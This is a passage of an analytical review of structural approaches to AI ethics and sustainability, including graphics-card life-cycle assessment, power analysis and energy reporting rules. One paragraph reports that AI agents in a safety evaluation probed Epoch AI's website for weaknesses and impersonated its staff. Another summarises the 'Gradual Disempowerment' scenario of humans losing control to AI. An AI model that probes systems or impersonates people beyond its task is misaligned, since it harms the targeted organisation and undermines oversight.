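Recent data on AI are consistent with a rebound but don't prove one. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling 13-fold a year. Estimates vary widely with the test and the level of performance, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites some from 3-fold to 1,000-fold. Meanwhile, the capacity to run AI agents rose 4.6-fold in a year and raw computing capacity rose 2.6-fold, according to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Running all the chips at the same rate as before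 would take more electricity unless chips became 2.6 times as energy-efficient in that year.

Price is a poor stand-in for energy, because it also falls when a company accepts a thinner profit margin. Capacity is not the same as use, and companies buy chips partly because models can do more than they could a year ago. Showing a rebound would require an estimate of how much AI people would have used if its price had not fallen.

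Bolte and van Wynsberghe write that only large corporations and states can currently afford to develop AI, and that greater efficiency would make it cheaper, with both good and bad consequences, but they do not pursue the point. If more people could afford to build AI, a few companies would have less power over it, but total energy use might rise. A structural approach reveals both effects but offers no way to choose between them.

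### Whose interests the artefact level serves

Bolte and van Wynsberghe also use "structural" for an analysis of power. Drawing on four writers, they ask why regulators and the public prefer to talk about single systems. Henrik Skaug Sætra argues that engineers and developers start from the technology they have and look for problems it can solve, which leads to techno-solutionism and treats symptoms instead of causes. Christoph Becker, a computer scientist, describes a habit of seeing every complex situation as a puzzle with a solution. Benedetta Brevini says that corporations with a record of opposing climate action welcome technical fixes because these excuse the status quo. Peter Dauvergne warns of an "environmentalism of the rich" that reflects the interests of the wealthy and hides the ways AI can damage the environment.

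They conclude that if the isolationist view and techno-solutionism are connected, the isolationist view may well benefit powerful actors at the expense of sustainability. They are right to be cautious, since they cite other theorists and describe no case in which a company steered a regulator towards rules for single systems. Even a proven case would only explain why the isolationist view is popular, since a carbon report can be accurate no matter who gains from it.

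A wider view can suit powerful interests just as well, as the electric car also shows. In a 2026 report, the Technical University of Munich criticised the European Union for regulating only exhaust emissions and argued for counting a car's whole life cycle. According to DW, the report listed BMW, Audi and Volkswagen as supporters of this approach. All three make petrol cars and are major donors to the university. Bavaria's premier, Markus Söder, then cited science in calling for an end to the phase-out of combustion engines. A life-cycle assessment takes in mines, factories and power stations, but it still measures only one product, so it falls short of what Bolte and van Wynsberghe want.

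The paper is easier to assess if the two meanings of "structural" are kept separate, because someone could accept that total energy use depends on more than a model's design and still doubt that corporate interests explain why regulators look at models. Bolte seems to agree that the two don't always go together. In the abstract of her February 2025 talk in Illinois Tech's *Sustainable AI*, she says that the structural approach moves AI ethics towards political philosophy "sometimes but not always".

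### Better design or better structures

According to Bolte and van Wynsberghe, the second wave relies on better design to change structures, while the third expects better design to result from structural change. They stress that second-wave authors know about structural problems. A computer scientist who corrects a biased model knows that the bias came from society but fixes the model, whereas a third-wave author would intervene in the institutions that commission and use it.

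In practice, policy and technology influence each other. European limits on exhaust emissions pushed carmakers towards electric models, which is the order the third wave describes. But politicians could hardly have planned to phase out the combustion engine before engineers had built a usable alternative.

The reversal can also serve as a test of van Wynsberghe's own proposals from 2021.

| Proposal from 2021 | What it assesses | Who would have to act |
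|---|---|---|
| Compulsory carbon reports | Each case of training or tuning | Lawmakers, then companies and public institutions |
| Proportionality framework | One model and its intended task | Bodies such as the European Commission |
| Stopping a run that emits too much | One training run | Lawmakers, then developers |
| Government taskforces | The environmental impact of AI in general | Governments |
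| Money for smaller firms working on sustainable AI | Companies | Public funders |

The first three proposals assess single models, so by their level of analysis they belong to the second wave. But each also changes the rules in order to change what developers build, which is how Bolte and van Wynsberghe describe the third wave. The result of the test therefore depends on whether one looks at what a policy measures or how it is meant to work. Bolte and van Wynsberghe cite the 2021 paper among works that draw attention to AI's hardware, but they do not apply the test to it. They acknowledge that much of the literature on Sustainable AI stays at the artefact level.

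The distinction matters, for example, in setting a legal limit on emissions from training. A limit for each model would be a structural intervention, but it would address only individual artefacts, so a company could obey it and still train ten times as many models. A limit on the company's total emissions would close that gap, though its staff would still need to measure individual training runs to know whether the company was complying.

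### Bias and fairness

If the third wave is a move from objects to structures, it need not concern the environment. Bolte and van Wynsberghe argue that research on bias and fairness has made the same move. Computer scientists first defined fairness in statistical terms, such as the distribution of a model's decisions across groups, because engineers can calculate and correct a distribution. For example, if a company's hiring software selects too few women, an engineer can adjust it until it selects men and women at the same rate.

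Anna Lauren Hoffmann objected in 2019 that such corrections leave in place the social hierarchies that produced the unequal outcome and adopt the group categories those hierarchies rely on. Ruha Benjamin noted the same year that an algorithm may sort people along racial lines even if nobody gives it data on race. Its apparent neutrality can then make a racially divided workforce look justified. Matthew Le Bui and Safiya Umoja Noble traced the dominance of the statistical approach to classical liberalism and corporate solutionism, and called for a moral framework that addresses economic inequality and power. In the hiring example, these writers would also ask who decided what a good applicant looks like, and why the company had so few women for the algorithm to learn from.

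The parallel is convincing, but it weakens van Wynsberghe's original claim. Sustainable AI was the whole of her third wave in 2021, but it is now one part of a wider movement, and Bolte and van Wynsberghe say that structural approaches came before the interest in the environment. They also recognise that this movement owes much to older fields, including feminist theory and science and technology studies, and leave open whether AI ethics is merely repeating a change that happened elsewhere. They say only that Sustainable AI "has a shot" at being a "game-changer".

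### Objections to the three-wave history

Kind questioned her own version of the history in December 2020, after Google fired Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who was best known for technical work on ethical harms and had criticised the risks of large language models. Kind wrote in VentureBeat that her August vision of a field united around power, justice and structural change had been overly simplistic at best and naive at worst. She had also accused technology companies of co-opting researchers who worked on technical fixes. She now thought she had overlooked how those researchers challenge power from the inside.

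Kind still wanted structural change, including competition reform, regulation and protection for whistleblowers, but she had come to think that technical research could itself undermine the orthodoxy behind unethical technology. Bolte and van Wynsberghe could reply that they classify approaches, not people, and that they credit the second wave with an awareness of social structures. This would defend their definitions, but not the suggestion that artefact-level work tends to serve the powerful. Their own field provides a counterexample, since van Wynsberghe built her 2021 case on Strubell and colleagues' measurements of individual models.

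Structural criticism may also leave nobody responsible, as Bolte and colleagues had already granted in 2022. In response, Bolte and van Wynsberghe cite Lin and Chen, who argue in their work on structural injustice that responsibility for shaping society extends well beyond AI engineers and recommend collective action. This answer covers who shares the responsibility but not how much each of them has to do. A more practical answer is that most structures have parts for which someone in particular is responsible. The electric car's emissions depend on the fuel a power company burns, the rules an energy regulator sets and the contracts a battery maker signs with a mine, and a structural analysis can identify all three parties.

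The weakest part of the history is its account of the first wave, which Bolte and van Wynsberghe define by its focus on "abstract and non-existent technology". Much of that technology now exists. In October 2026 AI agents taking part in another organisation's safety evaluation probed Epoch AI's website for weaknesses and impersonated its staff, though they obtained no private data. The following month Epoch AI tested six models on its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. AI that could replace people across the economy is therefore still a prediction, but ethicists who study how AI agents escape control can now use real cases.

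Research on catastrophic risk has also taken a structural turn. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how humanity could lose control without AI systems rebelling. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they depend on human work. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' labour has a reason to keep them healthy and represented. If AI does the work and AI companies pay the taxes, that reason weakens, and the companies can use their wealth to push laws and public opinion towards replacing more people. Each step makes the next one harder to resist. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that making individual AI systems follow their designers' intentions would not be enough. Bolte and van Wynsberghe make a very similar point about making individual models sustainable.

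*Gradual Disempowerment* shares its subject with the first wave and its approach with the third. Bolte and van Wynsberghe's classification has no place for such work because it defines the first wave by topic and the other two by level of analysis. They accuse much of the first wave of technological determinism, and that criticism may still partly apply to this paper. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI.

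Bolte and van Wynsberghe do not claim that the first wave is over. They mention that the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, which studied existential risk, closed in 2024, but warn against reading much into it. Other institutes continue the work, and in 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

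## Supply chains, power and measurement, 2024–2026

Bolte and van Wynsberghe urged ethicists to study the structures around AI but analysed few of them in detail. In 2025 van Wynsberghe and her co-authors attempted such analysis in two works. One is a handbook chapter on power. For the other, researchers took apart a graphics card used to train AI and traced its environmental impact from mining to disposal.

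### Power at three levels

Gry Hasselbalch, a data ethicist, had served with van Wynsberghe on the European Commission's expert group. Hasselbalch and van Wynsberghe (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Power and Sustainability*, begin with people who bear the harms of AI but take no part in debates about it. They describe miners and communities living among discarded electronics as "voiceless". Tracing the minerals and the waste reveals groups that a study of biased software would miss. Van Wynsberghe had already spoken of "blood minerals" in her 2022 interview with AlgorithmWatch. However, Hasselbalch and van Wynsberghe describe no particular mine or dump, and report nothing that the people there have asked for.

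They use the term "data pollution" for all the harm that collecting, storing and processing data does to the natural, social and personal environment. The security expert Bruce Schneier compared data to pollution in 2006 because every information process produces data. Dennis Hirsch and Jonathan King later advised companies to manage privacy breaches and discrimination as they manage industrial pollution. The legal scholar Omri Ben-Shahar added the most to the comparison. He wanted an environmental law for data because privacy law mainly protects the person whose data a company holds, but data can also harm people who never handed any over. For example, if a campaign uses some voters' profiles to swing an election, the result affects everyone.

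The metaphor is less helpful for measuring harm. A leaked medical record and a biased search result can't be added together the way carbon emissions can, since a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally wherever it comes from. More data can also reduce harm, as when a more varied data set makes a model fairer. For environmental harm, Hasselbalch and van Wynsberghe drop the five-car figure and use a sounder one from the same 2019 study, that developing a language model, including all tuning and experiments, emitted about seven times as much carbon as an average person does in a year.

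Their method for studying power comes from Hasselbalch's earlier work and has three levels. The micro level concerns the design of a system. Their example is a developer in Argentina whose dependence on Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud locks in her choices. The meso level covers companies, governments and other institutions, such as a Silicon Valley social media company that makes its money from data and must apply European data protection law to its European users. At the macro level, states with different legal systems and political narratives negotiate over global rules. Hasselbalch and van Wynsberghe want researchers to look at all three levels, because they would miss the conditions designers work under if they studied only designers, and the differences between individual cases if they studied only world politics.

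The Argentinian developer is the most useful of these examples because her problem appears in the design of one product but comes from the market for cloud computing. She could write very efficient code and still have little influence over how the servers get their power. The other two examples concern data protection and diplomacy. None of the three involves a miner or a waste dump, so the analysis of power leaves out the people whom Hasselbalch and van Wynsberghe call voiceless.

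### Repairing AI

The 2022 definition of sustainability as maintaining a system's structure left open which systems deserve to be maintained. Hasselbalch and van Wynsberghe return to this problem, since an AI industry might be sustainable in this sense while keeping its worst practices going. They ask which practices society wants to maintain, and which it should repair or change.

They take the idea of repair from *Repairing AI* (2024), a chapter that Taylor Stone and van Wynsberghe wrote for a Routledge collection on the philosophy of maintenance. Van Wynsberghe had used the image before, in the abstract of her talk in SKEMA's *Seminar series on AI for sustainable value* (2023), where she invites the audience to imagine that AI is broken, meaning that its design and development raise serious ethical concerns. In the abstract of a keynote, *Repairing AI for Environmental Justice*, she asks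 how to repair the structures and practices that push environmental harm onto vulnerable groups.

Repair improves on the 2022 definition because it allows an ethicist to say that a system should not survive in its present form. But the word is awkward for a supply chain, because repair usually means restoring something to an earlier working state, and van Wynsberghe describes no earlier time when the AI industry treated miners fairly. She and Hasselbalch speak of a "transformative kind of repair", which is closer to building a different system. The word also suggests that the system being repaired is worth keeping, which some of her critics doubt.

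### Taking a graphics card apart

Sophia Falk, who wrote with van Wynsberghe on AI for sustainability in 2023, led the second project. *More than Carbon* (Falk, Ekchajzer and colleagues, 2025) studies the Nvidia A100, a graphics card (GPU) that was the most widely used hardware for training AI from 2020 until late 2023. Van Wynsberghe is one of the paper's eight authors.

Earlier studies had mostly used data from other kinds of computer. Falk and colleagues obtained broken A100s from cloud companies and separated the card into its casing, heat sink, circuit board, power components and main chip. They used hot sulphuric acid to expose and measure circuits hidden inside their packaging. Then they ground up most of the parts, heated the powder to 500°C to remove the plastic, dissolved what was left in acid and analysed which metals it contained. They used the results to produce a life-cycle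 assessment covering 16 kinds of environmental impact, which they applied to the training of two language models: BLOOM, trained in France, and OpenAI's GPT-4, trained in Iowa.

To work out how much of the hardware's impact belongs to one model, they divide the card's impact by the hours it works in its lifetime and multiply by the hours of training. This amounts to counting how many cards the training used up:

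cards used up = GPU hours of training ÷ working hours in one card's life

A card that runs non-stop for three years provides 26,280 hours. BLOOM took 1.08 million, or the working lives of about 41 cards. Making, shipping and disposing of one card emits the equivalent of 141 kg of carbon dioxide, so BLOOM's share of the hardware comes to 5.8 tonnes. At 400 watts per card, the training also used 432 megawatt-hours of electricity, which adds 38.9 tonnes on the French grid. Electricity therefore caused 87% of the emissions. (The paper's abstract says 96%, which does not fit its own figures.)

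| | BLOOM, France, 2022 | GPT-4, Iowa, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| GPU hours | 1.08 million | 57 million |
| Share of climate impact from electricity | 87% | 97% |
| Share of cancer-related toxicity from manufacturing | 99.6% | 94.5% |
| Share of mineral and metal depletion from manufacturing | 85% | 71% |
| Climate impact, in yearly budgets of one person | 53 | 11,522 |

Most of the carbon comes from running the cards, but manufacturing causes almost all of the cancer-related toxicity. Falk and colleagues conclude that research on AI suffers from "carbon tunnel vision". The heat sink, which is 98% copper by weight, causes 91% of the cancer-related impact of making the card.

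Falk and colleagues' results suggest that counting only carbon matters less for some models than for others. To compare different kinds of impact, they express each one in yearly budgets, each equal to one person's equal share of what the planet can bear. Training GPT-4 used the climate budgets of 11,522 people, but only 708 budgets for cancer-related toxicity and 678 for minerals and metals, so counting only carbon would still have identified the biggest problem. BLOOM ran mostly on nuclear power, so it used only 53 climate budgets but nearly 200 for fossil resources, a category that here includes uranium. Carbon is a worse guide to the total impact when the electricity is clean. Falk and colleagues acknowledge that these results do not show whether AI stays within planetary limits.

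The carbon figures are more reliable than the others in one respect, because replacing data from other sources with measurements changed them by less than 2% but raised the estimate for minerals and metals by about a third. But using a different industry database changes the carbon estimate for making the chip by around 50%. The GPT-4 column is even less reliable because it uses unofficial estimates of the model's size and training time. Falk and colleagues also leave out the servers, the cooling, the buildings, everything people do with a model after training, and illegal dumping. The communities that live with electronic waste are mostly missing here too.

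### One card and the system around it

*More than Carbon* assesses the life cycle of a single artefact, a graphics card, so by Bolte and van Wynsberghe's definitions it looks like a return to the second wave. But many of its results depend on information that nobody could get by examining the card.

The electricity grid is one of them. In 2023 Sasha Luccioni, another of the eight authors, estimated the emissions from BLOOM's electricity at 24.7 tonnes. The new estimate is 14 tonnes higher, mainly because it accounts for network losses and electricity trade with other countries. That difference is more than twice the emissions from all the hardware. Another is how long the card stays in use, which its owner decides even if engineers build it to last. If a data centre scraps its cards after one year instead of three, the manufacturing burden of each training run triples.

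Hasselbalch and van Wynsberghe's three levels would be useful here. For example, an engineer chooses a copper heat sink, a company sets the replacement cycle, and trade and mining law affect the conditions in which people extract the copper. Falk and colleagues provide evidence for such an analysis but do not carry it out.

They also cannot tell from their data who is harmed. Their unit for cancer-related toxicity estimates extra cases in the whole human population, and they point out that it does not distinguish severe harm to one person from slight harm to a million. They argue at length, drawing on other research, that poor communities near mines, factories and dumps suffer while richer countries enjoy the benefits, but their own measurements do not test this.

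Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2026), in *The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production*, move faster from measurements to a structural conclusion. They estimated the impact of making 174 Nvidia workstation cards released since 2013, found that the carbon footprint per card has risen steadily, and concluded that the field must accept "sufficiency", which means settling for less computing as well as making it more efficient. But a new card also does far more computing than an old one, so the trend does not show that manufacturing emissions have risen for a given amount of computing. Their finding that metal depletion stayed roughly constant shows even less, because the model assigns every card the same value for its heat sink, board and casing, which account for nearly all the metal. Their better argument is that switching a data centre to renewable electricity does nothing about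 the damage done in making its cards.

### Who pays and who decides

In *AI, climate change and justice*, Anand and Coeckelbergh (2026) examine two kinds of justice that a life-cycle assessment leaves out. Distributional justice concerns who bears the burdens of AI's environmental impact and who benefits. Procedural justice concerns who takes part in decisions about building and using AI. They apply both to the Global South, with India as their case study.

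One kind of justice can exist without the other. A mining company could pay a village generously without asking whether it wanted the mine, or could hold a public hearing and then ignore what people said. The complaint that miners have no voice is about procedure, so neither better measurement nor higher wages would resolve it.

India also doesn't fit a simple division between rich users and poor victims, because it is developing AI and is vulnerable to climate change. Falk and colleagues include people near chip factories among those who carry the burdens, and mention Taiwan's droughts, but Taiwan is also a wealthy economy that earns a great deal from chips. Comparing whole regions is too coarse, since the same country can include both people who benefit from AI and people who carry its burdens.

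### The third wave in 92 papers

If a third wave is under way, it should show up in what researchers publish. In *The ethics in sustainable AI*, Kudina, van Uffelen and colleagues (2026) searched Scopus, a database of academic literature, and narrowed 761 results to 92 papers on the environmental impact of AI. Two of these date from 2020 and 46 from 2023.

All 92 papers discuss energy use and emissions. Of these, 22 discuss materials, including electronic waste, 5 discuss water, and only 4 discuss both materials and water. Van Wynsberghe co-wrote two of those four, the 2022 papers on the ethics of desirability and on AI as infrastructure. Only three of the 92 papers, including these two, consider not building an AI system at all.

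Technical fixes were the most common remedy. Kudina and colleagues counted 65 proposals for better software, hardware or power supplies, 47 of them for software. Another 37 proposals called for changes to procedures or institutions, and 35 for ways to measure or report the impact. Seventy-three papers said developers should take responsibility, and 17 said policymakers should.

By Bolte and van Wynsberghe's criteria for a new wave, the subject has changed in this sample, but most researchers still work at the artefact level. Van Wynsberghe's papers are exceptions in the field.

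However, the sample is a poor test of anything later. Kudina and colleagues ran their search on 4 March 2024, four months before Bolte and van Wynsberghe published their paper, so no paper in it could have responded to theirs. They used a single database and left out preprints and monographs, which excluded some of the best-known structural work on AI, such as Kate Crawford's *Atlas of AI* and Benedetta Brevini's *Is AI Good for the Planet?*. They also looked only at the environment, while Bolte and van Wynsberghe count research on fairness as part of the same wave. A repeat of the search in September 2025 returned 2,144 results, nearly three times as many as the first. Kudina and colleagues expect most of these to be irrelevant and did not classify them.

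Kudina and colleagues also criticise the philosophers, whose papers mostly offer general directions. They want ethicists to work through the dilemmas that arise in particular applications. One example, from a paper in the sample, is how to weigh the diseases AI might help to cure against the damage to health from climate change, to which data centres contribute. Kudina and colleagues admit that focusing only on such cases would again neglect structural problems.

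### Sustainable AI and the status quo

Schütze (2024), in *The Problem of Sustainable AI*, argues more radically that the pursuit of sustainable AI protects the economic system responsible for the damage. He describes AI in three ways, as a tool, as a network of infrastructure, data and labour, and as an ideology. Van Wynsberghe's AI for sustainability roughly matches the first and her sustainability of AI the second. He credits her with exposing the tension between them, but asks why people still pursue sustainable AI once they know the harm AI does. He answers that they believe technology will make up for the failures of capitalism, a belief that suits companies whose profits depend on collecting data. Critics of AI's footprint can end up helping those companies, because everyone can agree on technology that is ethical and green.

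Schütze borrows an analogy from the journalist Elizabeth Kolbert. Engineers reversed the flow of the Chicago River to serve industry, which later gave an invasive fish, the Asian carp, a route to the Great Lakes. They then electrified part of the river to stop it. Schütze thinks that using AI against climate change follows the same logic, with each attempt at control requiring another. He asks why anyone would monitor a forest that had been healthy all along.

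But many forests are not healthy now, and satellite images can show where people are felling them. Schütze himself reports that the electric barrier has also worked so far. He grants that AI may help with water, energy and transport, and calls its costs considerable, but never compares the costs with the benefits. The origin of a technology also doesn't determine what it can do, since companies make solar panels for profit too. His argument works better as a description of a research field. Kudina and colleagues found that 81 of the 92 papers they examined assume AI can become more sustainable if people adopt the recommended solution.

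Schütze and van Wynsberghe have both drawn on Feenberg, deny that technology follows a course of its own, and want people to ask whether a system is needed. Robbins and van Wynsberghe had written that when people ask whether a model is worth its environmental impact, the answer "will often be no". Schütze wrote before the structural turn and was responding to the 2021 paper, so some of his criticism fits her earlier position better.

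Van Wynsberghe and Schütze disagree about what to do next. She wants to repair the structures that produce AI, and thinks that using AI for sustainability "holds great promise". Schütze would probably distrust the word "repair", since he endorses the complaint that reformers always want to fix AI systems rather than do without them. But he doesn't describe an alternative in any detail. A town council deciding on a planning application for a data centre would learn from him that it is allowed to refuse, but little else.

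### Energy reports and local votes

Lawmakers and voters have since acted on both the model and the infrastructure. Under Annex XI of the EU AI Act, developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, must document each model's known or estimated energy consumption. This duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission can enforce it from August 2026. Like the carbon reports van Wynsberghe called for in 2021, the documentation covers one model at a time. Developers must show it to regulators on request but need not publish it, and the annex does not require information on water, metals or how often a company replaces its chips.

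In November 2026, Americans voted on data centres in local ballots. Kudina and colleagues had already noted growing public opposition to them. Opponents commonly object to higher utility bills, water use and air pollution, and voters could form a view on these issues without knowing which models a data centre would run. But a town can only refuse a site within its own borders. The company may build somewhere with a dirtier grid or less political influence, and people who live near the copper mines had no vote.
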